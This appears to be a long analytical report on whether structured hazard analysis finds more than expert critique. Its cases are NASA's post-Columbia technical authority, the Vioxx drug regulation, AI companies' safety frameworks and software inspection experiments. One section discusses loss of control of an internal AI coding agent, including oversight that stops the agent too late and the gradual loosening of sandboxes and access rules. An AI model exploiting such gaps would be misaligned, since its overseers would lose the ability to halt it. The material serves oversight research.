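The strongest part of the result is that the MIT group missed nothing on NASA's list. It did so even though a fixed procedure could easily make analysts overlook whatever does not fit the worksheet, and people inside an agency usually know things that academics don't. The result also follows the same pattern as Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA finds everything the older engineering methods find and more.

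The result depends heavily on how the MIT group matched the two lists, which its summary of the comparison does not explain. A broad entry such as "inadequate standards" could cover many specific worries. If one of NASA's experts had written that a particular standard for heat-resistant tiles was out of date, the MIT list would have counted as already including that concern, even though the expert's version was more useful.

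The difference in length is harder to interpret. The MIT group drew a wider boundary, with a control structure that included NASA's administrator, Congress and the White House. The group says this accounts for only a small part of the difference. Even so, the entries added by the wider boundary are weak evidence about the procedure, since NASA's experts could have discussed Congress if their task had included it. In interviews for a later MIT study, NASA staff, who used no worksheet, repeatedly mentioned congressional support and funding.

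NASA's experts also had the narrower purpose of choosing topics for one review. They may have thought of many of the other risks and dropped them as minor or unlikely, and the MIT group concedes that nobody can tell. The MIT group later shortened its own list for the same review by separating out the immediate concerns. It would be fairer to compare NASA's 100 risks with that shorter list than with all 250.

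The longer list also contained considerable overlap. The MIT group acknowledges that many risks for different people were closely related because their jobs were related. Schedule pressure, for example, could appear separately for the chief engineer and for each type of warrant holder. If each of NASA's risks had become two or three entries in the MIT list, the totals would have been about 100 and 250 without any new weakness being found. The MIT group says it found additional risks but does not identify them in its summary of the comparison. Even the missing complaints channel may have been on NASA's list.

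The MIT analysts were also experts. Leveson had a long personal association with NASA, and for an earlier simulation of the shuttle programme, the group had interviewed current and former employees and read accident reports and books on NASA's safety culture. The comparison was therefore between two sets of experts, only one of which used a procedure, and some of the difference may come from who the experts were.

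The group also had an interest in the outcome. Dulac and colleagues wrote in 2007 that their main concern in this study was whether their approach worked for a real, complex organisation. The developers have continued to apply STPA to public bodies. For example, MIT lists a report on health information technology at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, whose four authors include Leveson and Thomas. Further applications by the developers can show that the method is usable in different places, but they do not replace a comparison run by outsiders.

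The MIT group's next NASA study gives some idea of what interviews produce instead. Dulac and colleagues had too little time and money to generate a complete list of risks with STPA, so they interviewed 44 NASA employees over three months, a method they called "less complete". They asked each person for the three to five factors that would most affect safety in developing new spacecraft. The recurring answers were mostly broad, such as keeping schedule pressure reasonable and encouraging people to speak up. Encouraging people to speak up is sensible, but that recommendation does not reveal that an engineer's only channel for a complaint runs through the person the complaint is about.

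The interviews did reveal disagreement that a reading of NASA's plans could have missed. The MIT group asked staff who should hold a series of safety responsibilities, such as approving hazard analyses or deciding what counts as an anomaly, and staff disagreed to some extent about every one. NASA was reorganising at the time, which explains some of the confusion, but a gap analysis based on documents would have recorded a single owner for each responsibility.

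A NASA task group assessed, one by one, how well the agency had carried out the Columbia board's recommendations for returning to flight. That summer, seven of its members raised a related concern in *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005). They warned that these separate assessments might make the whole effort look better than it was. A gap analysis also works through requirements one at a time and could create the same impression, though the members were not discussing the MIT study.

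### What became of the extra risks

The additional risks would be more convincing if some of them had later caused problems, but the authority did not last long enough for a good test. By the time NASA issued its formal policy on the authority in July 2005, the agency had a new administrator, Michael Griffin. In 2006 NASA was already replacing the warrant holders with a system that gave technical authority to the existing engineering organisations at each of its centres. Dulac and colleagues warned in 2007 that their 2005 models needed updating because NASA was changing so quickly.

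Several of the risks therefore never had a chance to materialise. Once NASA decided to do without warrant holders, it didn't need to find successors to the first ones, and the lack of a channel for complaints about them no longer mattered. Later NASA rules do protect dissenting opinions, but NASA (2013) traces that protection to the Columbia board's report, so it cannot count as a success for the MIT analysis.

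The warning about unclear responsibilities has better support. In May 2006 Griffin told staff that there was still some confusion over who "owned" which requirements. But his complaint was partly about a different boundary, between individual programmes' requirements and the agency's engineering standards, and it came during the change to the new system. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describe the later arrangement, with separate authorities for engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medicine. Giving the safety organisation its own authority may have reduced the overlap that the MIT group had noticed, though there is no evidence that NASA did so because of the group's report.

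The MIT group had also considered lack of support within NASA an immediate concern, and NASA abandoned the original design within about a year. This does not show that the group's prediction was correct, because a new administrator with his own ideas about how the agency should work ordered the change. A reorganisation of that kind can end a popular arrangement as easily as an unpopular one.

The group's simulation came closer to a forecast. Dulac and colleagues had added the authority to their earlier model of the shuttle programme. In the 2007 account, they ran the model 200 times, varying the assumptions about the authority by up to 30 per cent in either direction. In more than three-quarters of the runs, the authority stayed effective and risk remained low for a long time. In the rest, it quickly lost credibility, for example because it had too few resources or no power over operational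 decisions, and accidents became frequent. These shares depend on the range of assumptions the group chose, so they are not probabilities. The authority also stays in place in both patterns, whereas NASA redesigned the real one before either could develop.

The group's single hazard, "poor engineering and management decision-making", was so broad that anyone who looks for confirmation in later events will probably find it. In 2026 NASA replaced the head of its space operations directorate and the manager of its commercial crew programme after problems with the 2024 test flight of Boeing's Starliner spacecraft. SpacePolicyOnline's *Two Top NASA Spaceflight Leaders Replaced* explains that an internal review and a separate advisory panel had criticised how NASA made decisions about the flight, although both astronauts returned safely on another spacecraft. The hazard would describe this episode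 and many others at large engineering organisations. The episode took place two decades after the 2005 list was written and under a different system, so it is not evidence that the list was accurate.

### Vioxx

The case of the painkiller Vioxx differs because the harm had already occurred when the analysis began. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug in May 1999. In March 2000, its manufacturer, Merck, announced that one of its trials had found twice the cardiovascular risk with Vioxx as with an older painkiller, but argued that the older drug was protecting patients. The FDA never ordered a trial against a placebo. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004 over evidence that long-term use at high doses increased the risk of heart attack and stroke. One FDA scientist's study associated the drug with more than 27,000 heart attacks or deaths.

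The US Government Accountability Office and the Institute of Medicine each published a major expert review, and Merck commissioned a third. A 2007 law then gave the FDA new responsibilities and powers. Couturier, a researcher advised by members of the MIT group, later used STAMP to examine whether the changes would work.

His gap analysis found no obvious gaps. Every safety requirement had somebody responsible for it, and some had several. For example, the FDA, the drug companies and doctors all had to watch for harmful effects. Yet the system kept a dangerous drug on sale for more than five years. A gap analysis shows whether each duty is assigned to someone, but that person may lack the information, money or motive to perform it. The accord's table would similarly look better if the drafters put one executive in charge of repairs, even if that executive's bonus depended on releasing the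 model on time.

Couturier then studied the pressures on each party. Vioxx brought Merck $2.5 billion in 2003, or 11 per cent of its revenue, so the company had a strong reason to keep selling it. Doctors needed safety information from sources other than Merck's sales representatives. He built these influences into a simulation, in which more prescriptions bring in more revenue, which pays for more advertising, which leads to more prescriptions. Reports of side effects should slow this growth, but they arrive late. Doctors had written millions of Vioxx prescriptions before the first severe effects came to light.

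He concluded that most of the changes in the 2007 law would help, a few might do harm, and some necessary ones were missing. The Institute of Medicine's recommendations and the law had concentrated on the FDA, while his analysis led to recommendations for nearly every party in the system, including doctors. He expected the improvements at the FDA to erode under pressures that the law did not address.

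The wider scope is an advantage, and it follows from a method that makes the analyst draw everyone who influences the outcome. It does not show that experts had overlooked the other parties, because a law that changes the FDA's powers will mostly concern the FDA, whatever its drafters think about doctors. Some scientists and regulators already worried about the agency's dependence on fees from drug companies, which supplied more than half the funding of its drug centre in 2004. Other critics had suggested taking drug testing away from manufacturers, which would have changed the industry much more than the law did.

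Couturier also had the benefit of hindsight, because he could build on the experts' recommendations and lawsuits had revealed many of Merck's internal practices. His results therefore cannot show what STAMP would have found in 1999, or what he would have found without the experts. His prediction that a few of the law's changes would be counterproductive is easier to test because it concerns later events, but testing it would require a record of how each of those changes worked in practice.

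## What has hazard analysis found in AI companies' safety frameworks, and was it new?

Few people have applied hazard analysis to AI companies. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, in their February 2026 review *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, called the use of established risk and hazard techniques on the most advanced AI "comparatively limited". The study that deals most directly with safety frameworks, published by Carlucci and colleagues in June 2026, reported about 50 gaps and inconsistencies in what companies disclose. Other researchers had already published criticisms of the same frameworks, so it is possible to check how much of the main result was new.

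### A company built from public documents

Carlucci and colleagues studied a company whose staff use an AI agent to write and change the company's own code. They focused on loss of control, which they define as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes an AI makes to the company's systems in time to prevent serious harm. They chose internal use because an agent there may have access to the code and infrastructure that its own training and testing depend on.

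The governance findings come from STECA, a method that starts from an early description of a system, which engineers call a "concept of operations". AI companies do not publish such a document, so the researchers wrote one for a generic company. They drew on the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, on the companies' risk reports and descriptions of new models, and on legislation, chiefly California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act. They saved press investigations, whistleblowers' accounts and research on working practices for a later check, so that the first pass would cover only what companies and legislators had formally stated.

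From this document the analysts built a table of 21 control relationships. Each row lists a controller, a directive, the process it acts on and the feedback that returns. The fifteen controllers are five AI systems, four pieces of infrastructure and six human roles, which range from code reviewer to an executive-level safety officer. Where the sources did not supply an entry, the analysts wrote "absent" rather than guess. The exception was practices so common in the industry that silence would not reasonably suggest a company lacks them. The analysts assumed these were in place but recorded who configures and audits them as unknown.

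Under that last rule, a company that uses a standard safeguard but has never publicly described who administers it will be counted as having a gap, however well it runs the safeguard.

### Three patterns

Many of the roughly 50 items concern monitoring and code review, which companies describe in some detail. On these items, the analysts mostly ask whether there is enough of a safeguard, such as whether staff can review code as fast as the agent produces it. Public documents do not contain the figures needed to answer such questions.

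The public record is thinner on governance, and the authors pick out three patterns. One is that several duties have no named executor. The documents mention four things that the company does or must do without identifying the role that does them:

- maintaining the policy on which internal resources the model may use;
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and summarising it every quarter;
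- pausing, restricting or rerouting the model's work if confidence in it drops;
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

Two of these, the risk assessment and the incident reports, come from SB 53, which requires an incident report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. The paper calls the missing name for the risk assessment especially notable because outsiders ought to be able to verify a legal duty. The finding is somewhat weaker than it looks because a statute usually places a duty on the company and lets the company choose the person, so an analysis of statutory duties will nearly always find missing names. It would be stronger if a company's own account of how it complies also left out the name.

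The documents also do not identify who writes and updates the rules that four safeguards enforce: access controls, a list of commands the agent may run without approval, automated tests that flag security-related code changes, and sandboxes, which are restricted environments for the agent to work in. Code reviewers look at changes one at a time, so a long series of small exceptions could loosen a policy without anyone being responsible for noticing. This resembles an entry on the MIT group's list for NASA, in which standards stay the same while conditions change.

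The remaining pattern is an imbalance of authority. The safety officer may authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete, but Carlucci and colleagues found no named counterpart with the authority to reduce a model's use.

This claim seems to conflict with another row of the paper's table, which gives the same officer the power to "authorise or restrict" capability levels, training and the scope of deployment. That row may cover decisions made in advance, while withdrawing a model already in use falls under the row on pausing and restricting. But pausing and restricting is one of the four duties with no named executor, so in that case the imbalance repeats a gap already counted. The missing owner of the access policy is also counted twice, once among the four duties and once among the four safeguards. Without these overlaps, the three patterns contain about seven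 separate gaps.

### What the other two methods added

The STPA analysis used a much simpler control structure with three controllers: a safety and security oversight team, a software engineer and the agent itself. It covered seven directives and listed 22 unsafe control actions. The one discussed at length is a stop order from the oversight team that comes after the agent has already produced something harmful. Two of the causes given are a slow approval procedure and a warning that does not reach the team in time.

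They used a large language model to propose causes for all 22, which gave about 250 scenarios. They checked the scenarios and found them far too detailed for such a simple system, so they had a separate instance of the model group them into roughly 30 types. The types include staff who see that they should act but would face personal or organisational consequences for it, and controllers who each assume somebody else is dealing with the problem. The authors warn that the language model may have skewed which causes they considered.

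The main result from FRAM, which looks at ordinary variation in everyday work, is drift, the gradual loosening of safeguards. The company's policies set permissions, review requirements and alert thresholds, and the same pressures, such as the wish to work faster and fatigue from false alarms, push the company to relax all of them. Each relaxation may be reasonable, but they all weaken the safeguards. Protection can also weaken suddenly if the company upgrades its model overnight while its monitoring remains calibrated to the old one.

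STECA shows that the public record has no one in charge of updating the rules. This has some practical importance because FRAM describes the drift that could result if no one inside the company is in charge of them either. The authors suggest running STECA first, then STPA, then FRAM, though they ran all three in parallel. They also report discarding two FRAM results, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed and the other because it turned out to be ordinary software quality management.

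### What the authors claim

Carlucci and colleagues report that the public record does not identify an owner for companies' access policies, but they do not claim that any company lacks one. They call their results exploratory and do not rank the gaps they found, because ranking would require incident histories and other data that only the companies have.

The authors argue that the three methods add value because all of them produced findings that model-focused assurance, which tests what a model can do and how it tends to behave, would not have revealed. This is surely correct, but it is a low bar, because no test of a model's abilities could show who maintains the access policy. They chose this comparison because model testing dominates current practice and no settled standard exists for managing the risks of general-purpose AI. They did not compare their results with those of experts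 who read the same frameworks without a procedure, so the study leaves open whether such readers would have found the same gaps.

### Known worries in a new form

Sceptics can argue from this study that hazard analysis mainly formalises what the analysts already believed, because the analysts choose the system boundary, the losses and the hazards. Carlucci and colleagues put the boundary at the edge of the company, which leaves out regulators and competitors, and defined losses from the company's point of view. One of the eight hazards they wrote is that the agent works faster than the oversight process can detect a problem and intervene. The STPA result they chose to highlight is an oversight team that stops the agent too late because of delays. On this view, the analysis showed them where the problem might appear, but they already believed it existed.

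Prompts can also draw out only what an analyst is able to recognise. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides a table of prompts and "guidewords" to help analysts find ways that people could lose control of an AI system. The table lists how each part of a basic loop, in which people control a process that contains an AI, could go wrong. Its entries include AI development that outpaces regulation, dependence on AI because it is so valuable, and the gap in speed between an AI and the people overseeing it. These concerns are familiar in AI safety, and a specialist would probably recognise every one, though a newcomer may benefit from seeing them arranged by part.

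Barrett and colleagues did not compare their table with one built on any other method, and they state that, to their knowledge, no hazard analysis technique can guarantee finding every hazard. The loop they examined leaves out higher levels of management and regulation, so it is of limited help with a governance plan.

Generic causes also recur from one analysis to the next. Mylius demonstrated STPA on a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent inside a company. He took the hazards from an existing threat model, and the causes he found included competitive pressure. Carlucci and colleagues describe a similar type of cause, in which a controller knows the safe action but has reasons not to take it. The MIT group found schedule pressure at NASA, and Couturier found the pull of sales revenue at Merck. All of these findings may well be true, but an experienced critic would suggest causes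 this common before reading the plan, as the former negotiator did with the accord.

### What a procedure can add

The questions in a procedure can lead to new findings even when the principles behind them are old. Everyone in safety engineering knows that a rule needs an owner, but someone reading a long safety framework may not stop at the list of approved commands and ask who owns it. An analyst who must fill in a controller for every row has to ask. The procedure can therefore reveal new instances of a known type of weakness. The missing complaints channel at NASA was also such an instance, since it was already known without STPA that people should be able to complain about their supervisors.

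Mylius makes a similar argument for STPA, but he concedes that other systematic methods might produce similar results. His claim is therefore about systematic methods in general and only partly about STPA. He did not compare the results with those of someone searching the same scenario unaided.

The argument depends on the analysts answering every question. In the STPA table by Carlucci and colleagues, the column for directives that stop too soon or last too long is empty for all seven directives, with no reasons given. Some of the blanks make sense, because the question about duration applies only to directives that continue for a while, and stopping an agent is a single event. But a temporary change to an agent's permissions can easily remain in force after the task that required it has ended, and the first hazard the paper lists is an agent with more permissions than its task needs. Carlucci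 and colleagues say they cover only a subset of what a full analysis would produce, so this blank may be unfinished work. Still, it shows that a grid does not ensure that analysts consider every question if they can leave a cell empty without saying why.

The STECA table is a better example of enumeration. Missing entries are marked "absent", so a reader can see both that the analysts asked the question and what they concluded. They found the missing owners of the access policy, the command list, the automated tests and the sandboxes by asking who was responsible for safeguards that were otherwise well described.

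### Had critics already made the same points?

Two earlier studies of company frameworks provide a test of whether the hazard analysis findings were new. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a score for each company on each criterion, with reasons and supporting quotations. Overall scores were low, ranging from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic.

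Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, applied affordance analysis to one company's framework. This method classifies whether a document allows, encourages, requests, demands or refuses particular actions by each party. They concluded that OpenAI's framework requests some safety measures and demands none. Part of their reasoning, that the framework is only a PDF file, would apply equally to any voluntary policy.

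The table shows the closest match in these two studies for each pattern that Carlucci and colleagues reported.

| Pattern | Closest earlier criticism | Published | How close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties with no named executor | Stelling and colleagues: companies define risk ownership poorly, and it is unclear who has the final say on a pause | December 2025 | Close |
| Safeguards that enforce a policy with no identified author | Stelling and colleagues: no company has a central function that coordinates risk management | December 2025 | Loose |
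| Authority to expand use of a model, with none to reduce it | Coggins and colleagues: OpenAI's chief executive can overrule the safety advisers, who cannot block the decision | September 2025 | Partial, and for one company |

Stelling and colleagues published the point about unassigned duties six months before the hazard analysis. They found that only Microsoft explicitly designated risk owners, and nine of the twelve companies scored 25 per cent or less on that criterion. They also noted that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" about important steps like pausing development. They credit earlier researchers with identifying weak governance. The hazard analysis was more specific about two of the remaining duties. Stelling and colleagues scored whether companies have procedures for escalating a problem, but did not ask who files the report to a regulator, and none of the criteria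 they discuss concerns who maintains the model's access to internal resources.

The imbalance of authority is harder to match because each study describes it differently. Coggins and colleagues point out that OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, can make decisions without the company's Safety Advisory Group. They object that the people who favour caution cannot stop a release. Carlucci and colleagues similarly object that nobody has the job of cutting back. Coggins and colleagues have the advantage of describing a real company and quoting the passages they rely on.

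Stelling and colleagues' scores also show an imbalance, although they did not present it as one. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 per cent for defining how they decide whether to develop or release a model. No company scored above 50 per cent for committing to halt development when safeguards prove insufficient, and eight scored 25 per cent or less. They also noted that OpenAI promises to halt further development at its most dangerous capability level but does not address withdrawing a model already in use. A reader who compared these results in December 2025 would have seen most of the pattern.

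The earlier work also contains evidence against the pattern. Coggins and colleagues quote a line in OpenAI's framework that allows the company's board to "reverse a decision" and require a different course. This is a published power to cut back, with a named holder. Carlucci and colleagues used the same April 2025 version of the framework, but none of their 21 rows contains this power. They mention "board-level safety oversight" in their concept of operations, and they seem to have lost the more specific power when they condensed several companies' documents into one. Coggins and colleagues doubt that the board would use the power effectively, because its attempt to hold the chief executive to account in 2023 failed. But a weak power is a different finding from a missing one and needs a different remedy.

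Combining several companies can also hide gaps. The generic company has an executive-level safety officer, on whom the claim about authority depends. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic described such a position in any detail, and eight of the twelve companies scored zero for it. An analyst would find no such officer at most companies, which is arguably a larger gap than an officer with lopsided powers.

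The finding about policies with no identified author is the most likely to be new. Stelling and colleagues touch on it, reporting that companies rarely commit to checking that their safeguards still work, with six of the twelve scoring 10 per cent or less. But neither they nor Coggins and colleagues ask who writes the rules that a sandbox or an access control applies. Other assessments may have covered this, such as the evaluation group METR's comparison of the common elements of company frameworks, or the ratings of companies' safety practices by the AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch. "No close match" therefore means only that these two studies do not contain one.

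This finding is also the hardest to confirm from outside. Most companies of this size presumably have somebody in charge of access rules, but have little reason to mention that person in a public policy on catastrophic risk. An employee could probably find out with one email. The most novel findings about the accord had the same weakness.

Anthropic issued a new version of its policy in February 2026, after Stelling and colleagues had published their scores. Carlucci and colleagues analysed the new version, so where the two studies agree about Anthropic, they are describing different texts. One of the four people who carried out the hazard analysis works at SaferAI, the organisation that published the scores. The hazard analysis paper does not cite the scores, and the analysts may not have used them, but they could easily have shared the same concerns before they began.

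The matches provide little evidence about unaided experts, because both earlier studies followed a set procedure. Stelling and colleagues used a checklist of 65 things that a good framework should contain, including a risk owner. Such a checklist records what other industries have learned, and anyone who applies it will find a missing owner without drawing a control structure. Much simpler methods had therefore already produced most of the findings about unassigned duties and one-sided authority. Using the control structure revealed more about the safeguards, because the analysts asked about each one separately and the checklist had no corresponding item.

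Applying STECA to one company's framework would remove the errors that come from combining several, and Carlucci and colleagues say the procedure would need no changes. Someone inside the company could then check whether each item marked "absent" is a real gap or just unpublished, perhaps as part of a pilot like the one Mylius has proposed.

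## In experiments, do structured methods find more than unaided reviewers?

Structured methods sometimes find more, but not reliably, and part of the gain may come from dividing the work among reviewers. The clearest evidence comes from software inspection, in which several people read a document to find its mistakes. Researchers can give every team the same document, vary only the method, and count how many of the known mistakes each team finds. AI companies' safety frameworks have no such list of known mistakes. Comparisons of STPA with older engineering methods are closer to the subject, but STPA's developers carried out or reported the comparisons that support the main claims for it.

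### Three ways of reading a specification

Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, studied how 48 graduate students in computer science read a requirements specification, the document that sets out what a program has to do. Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at the telecommunications company Lucent Technologies.

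Teams of three inspected two specifications, one for a system that monitors the water level in a steam generator (24 pages) and one for a car's cruise control (31 pages). The researchers counted 42 faults in the first and 26 in the second, all of which were either in the original documents or introduced by accident when the researchers adapted them to a standard format. Each reader searched alone for up to two hours, and then the team met to agree on a single list.

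Every reader received a list of fault types, such as missing functions, ambiguous statements and contradictions. Some readers had only this list and their own judgement, which is close to expert critique, though most critics don't have such a list. Others also had a checklist from industrial practice, with questions such as whether the specification clearly defines all interfaces. In the remaining teams, each reader followed a step-by-step procedure for finding a different class of fault: inconsistent data types, incorrect functions, or missing and ambiguous functions. The researchers called these procedures "scenarios", but they are unrelated to scenario exercises.

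The table gives the average share of the known faults that teams found.

| Readers and document | Own judgement | Checklist | Reading procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, water level | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Professionals, water level | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

Teams using reading procedures did best in every row of the table. Over both documents, professional teams using them found 38 per cent of the faults, while other professional teams found 21 per cent. For students, the figures were 51 and 35 per cent. Checklists, which Porter and Votta call the industry standard, did not help, and professionals who used one did worse than those who relied on their own judgement.

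The professional result rests on very few teams. The six Lucent teams carried out twelve inspections, four with each method, so the 38 per cent is an average of four results, two of them from the same team, that ranged from 27 to 55 per cent. Any team that began with the reading procedures also had to use them for the second document, because the researchers feared that it could not forget what it had learned. They concede that they cannot tell whether the teams that used only the procedures were more able to begin with.

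Even so, the difference between methods was large, and it was statistically significant among both students and professionals. Readers using the procedures also probably noticed many faults that their instructions did not mention. Porter and Votta estimated that the procedures addressed fewer than half of the known faults, but student teams using them found 51 per cent on average, and one team found 74 per cent of the faults in the water-level specification.

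The experiment did not measure false alarms. The report forms had a place to mark a complaint as mistaken, but the experiment's four measures counted only real faults found, gained or lost. A method that produced ten false alarms for every real fault would have scored as well as one that found the same faults with no false alarms. This matters for hazard analysis, which tends to produce long lists that somebody has to check.

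### Meetings

Porter and Votta also measured what the team meetings contributed. Among the professionals, 5.0 per cent of the known faults were first found at the meeting, while 6.7 per cent were faults that a reader had found alone but the team then left off its list. For students, the figures were 3.9 and 7.2 per cent. The net effect was about zero in each group, whatever method the readers had used.

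Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues may talk a reader out of a valid complaint, or that the reader may forget it or be unable to reconstruct it. Their teams met a day or two after reading. In industry, teams usually meet a week or two after reading, so they could lose more valid complaints.

This is some evidence against relying on the expert workshops that some AI companies mention in their frameworks. The evidence is limited because the people who wrote the specifications did not attend these meetings, and because the scores did not capture other benefits a good workshop may have, such as participants learning from one another or agreeing on what to fix. But a company could easily avoid the losses by collecting every participant's written notes before the discussion starts.

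### Procedure or division of labour?

Lanubile and Visaggio (1997), in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, independently repeated the comparison using the original researchers' materials. They found no evidence that the reading procedures helped, but did confirm that meetings added nothing. They list several possible explanations and describe difficulties in using the materials where the culture and skills were different. The original gain may therefore have depended on the readers or on how the researchers trained them.

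The original comparison also has a problem, because the teams that used reading procedures differed from the others in two ways. Their members followed step-by-step instructions, and each member looked for something different. This approach came partly from Parnas and Weiss, who had argued that inspections suffer when nobody has a particular responsibility or a systematic way of meeting it. Porter and Votta expected readers with the same general task to check the same things and leave the same gaps.

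Dividing the work among readers could help a team find many more faults, even if nobody reads more skilfully. Suppose a document has 100 faults and each of three readers finds 20. The team finds 20 faults in total if the readers all find the same ones, but 60 if they look in different places and find entirely different faults.

Lanubile and Calefato (2004), in *Assessing the Impact of Active Guidance for Defect Detection*, tested the effect of step-by-step guidance alone. Their readers, 43 graduate students at the University of Bari, used either step-by-step reading procedures or short, focused checklists. Both asked readers to take one particular perspective, so they differed only in the guidance. The study found no evidence that the guidance affected how many defects readers found or how quickly they found them. Readers also accepted the checklists more readily.

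One experiment with students cannot rule out a modest benefit from the instructions. It does suggest a simpler alternative to hazard analysis, in which experts divide up their reading. One reviewer of a safety framework could read only for timing, another for duties assigned to nobody, and a third for what happens when two officials disagree. Advocates of STPA could fairly reply that it supplies these topics, which somebody would otherwise have to think of. Once the topics are known, though, the full worksheet has to find more than the three readers do to justify the extra work.

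An experiment on a governance plan would therefore need three groups: experts who read freely, experts who divide the topics among themselves, and analysts who use STPA. Without the second group, if STPA found more, the reason could simply be that its analysts had looked in more places.

### Pooling the experiments

Software researchers have run many more experiments of this kind, usually small ones. *Analysis of Inspection Technique Performance*, by Dieste, Fernández and colleagues, found 48 experiments that assigned readers to methods at random. Only three used professionals, and the rest used students.

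Besides checklists, two methods appear often. In perspective-based reading, each reviewer takes the standpoint of a designer, a tester or an end user and produces something that person would need, such as a set of test cases. In usage-based reading, reviewers work through the ways people will use the system, starting with the most important.

Dieste and colleagues could combine 35 of the experiments. They divided the average result for the method named first by the average for the other, so a ratio of 1 means no difference and a ratio above 1 favours the first method. The table shows five of their results on how many defects reviewers found.

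| Methods compared | Document and scoring | Experiments | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist against own judgement | Requirements, teams | 6 | 0.94 | 0.58 to 1.53 |
| Perspective-based against own judgement | Design, teams | 6 | 1.02 | 0.64 to 1.61 |
| Perspective-based against own judgement | Design, individuals | 4 | 1.14 | 0.66 to 1.98 |
| Checklist against perspective-based | Requirements, individuals | 5 | 1.16 | 0.92 to 1.45 |
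| Checklist against usage-based | Design, individuals | 3 | 0.66 | 0.52 to 0.85 |

Dieste and colleagues found no significant evidence that reviewers with such guidance do better than reviewers who use their own judgement. But the intervals are too wide to rule out a large difference. The first row, for example, is compatible with checklists finding 40 per cent fewer defects or 50 per cent more. Dieste and colleagues also warn that their method of pooling tends to miss real differences. They could not pool the experiments that compared checklists with procedures like Porter's, because the reports did not give the averages, so the results largely leave out the most promising kind of procedure.

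*What do we know about perspective-based reading?* (Ciolkowski, 2009) pooled the experiments on teams that used this method. On requirements documents, these teams did better than teams without a method but worse than teams with checklists. Perspective-based reading is more elaborate than a checklist, so this result counts against the idea that more structure is always better. Ciolkowski also found strong signs of researcher bias, which is a particular worry where researchers designed the method they are testing.

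Usage-based reading, in which reviewers work through a design's uses in order of importance, is the one clear success in the table. Readers with checklists found about a third fewer defects than usage-based readers. The evidence is three experiments on design documents, with reviewers working alone, but the method resembles STPA in starting from what matters to the people concerned. A gap analysis follows the plan's own order, so it is closer to the checklist.

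### The claim that STPA finds everything

*An STPA Primer* (2013), a tutorial on the method, states Leveson and Thomas's claim for STPA more strongly than their handbook does. In its opening chapter, Leveson writes that the causes STPA identifies are a "superset" of those other techniques identify, meaning that STPA finds every cause they find. A single cause that a fault tree or an FMEA found and STPA missed would disprove this for the system concerned.

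The claim may mean that STPA can describe any cause the older methods can. Leveson's theoretical argument supports this, because the accident model behind STPA includes broken parts as well as unsafe interactions between working ones. The claim may also mean that people who use STPA will write down every cause they would have found with the older methods. That does not follow from the argument, because an analyst may not think of a failed valve even though STPA can describe one. Only comparisons on real systems can show whether analysts find these causes, and Leveson offers several.

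*Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (Leveson, 2004) describes one of these comparisons in detail. It concerned TCAS II, the equipment that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them how to avoid it. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, had already drawn a fault tree of the system for the US Federal Aviation Administration. The tree had nearly 300 boxes and covered a single hazard, a near collision in mid-air. Leveson considered it the best she had seen for a complex system that depends on software, so it was a demanding benchmark.

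Her group's STPA included more unsafe control actions and fuller explanations of why each might occur. MITRE left several branches of the fault tree undeveloped where a pilot's behaviour came in, with a note that the fault seemed to depend on human factors. In one case the pilot acts on information from the cockpit display and fails to avoid the other aircraft. An analyst using STPA would also ask what was missing or misleading on the display, and why.

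The most striking difference involves the mid-air collision over Lake Constance. One of the pilots received contradictory instructions from TCAS and the air traffic controller, and followed the controller's, which were wrong. The STPA included this conflict, but the fault tree did not. Leveson cautions against making too much of this difference, since her group already knew about the accident. She adds that STPA has analysts look specifically for conflicting orders from two controllers, which are awkward to fit into a fault tree.

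Some of the difference comes from how much each group decided to cover. MITRE chose to leave out human factors, which a fault tree can include. The tree also contained a type of advisory that TCAS had stopped using several years before the system was certified, so it was partly an analysis of an older design. Leveson's group had chosen TCAS partly because the tree existed, so the group may not have worked as independently as the MIT group did at NASA. MITRE had also begun by identifying each component's incorrect control actions, as STPA does, and Leveson sees this as the reason the two analyses were so similar. It also suggests that analysts can use STPA's best questions without adopting the rest of the method.

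Leveson attributes the advantage to STPA giving analysts criteria to follow, whereas a fault tree depends on their imagination. She notes that analysts could draw much of the STPA as a fault tree, so the advantage must come from the questions rather than the format.

The comparisons in the primer are much briefer. The table summarises the main ones as Leveson reports them.

| System | Compared with | Who applied STPA | Reported result |
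|---|---|---|---|
| US missile defence | Standard analyses, already complete | Two people | So many new flaws that deployment waited six months for repairs |
| Japanese cargo spacecraft | The fault tree that NASA required | Japan's space agency; Leveson and Thomas are among the authors of the published account | Everything in the fault tree, and more |
| A new air traffic procedure | The official fault and event trees | An MIT research project | Every cause in the official analysis, and many more |
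| A nuclear power plant design | Fault trees, event trees, FMEA and others | Experts in the method, for the Electric Power Research Institute | The only method to find the scenario of a real accident at that type of plant |
| A blood gas analyser | An FMEA by a team | One person, for an MIT master's thesis | 175 scenarios against 75 |

Only the spacecraft and the air traffic procedure directly support the superset claim, because they are the only cases where Leveson reports that STPA found everything on the older list. She and Thomas co-authored both published accounts. As with the NASA comparison, the result depends on who decides whether a broad entry on one list covers a narrow entry on the other.

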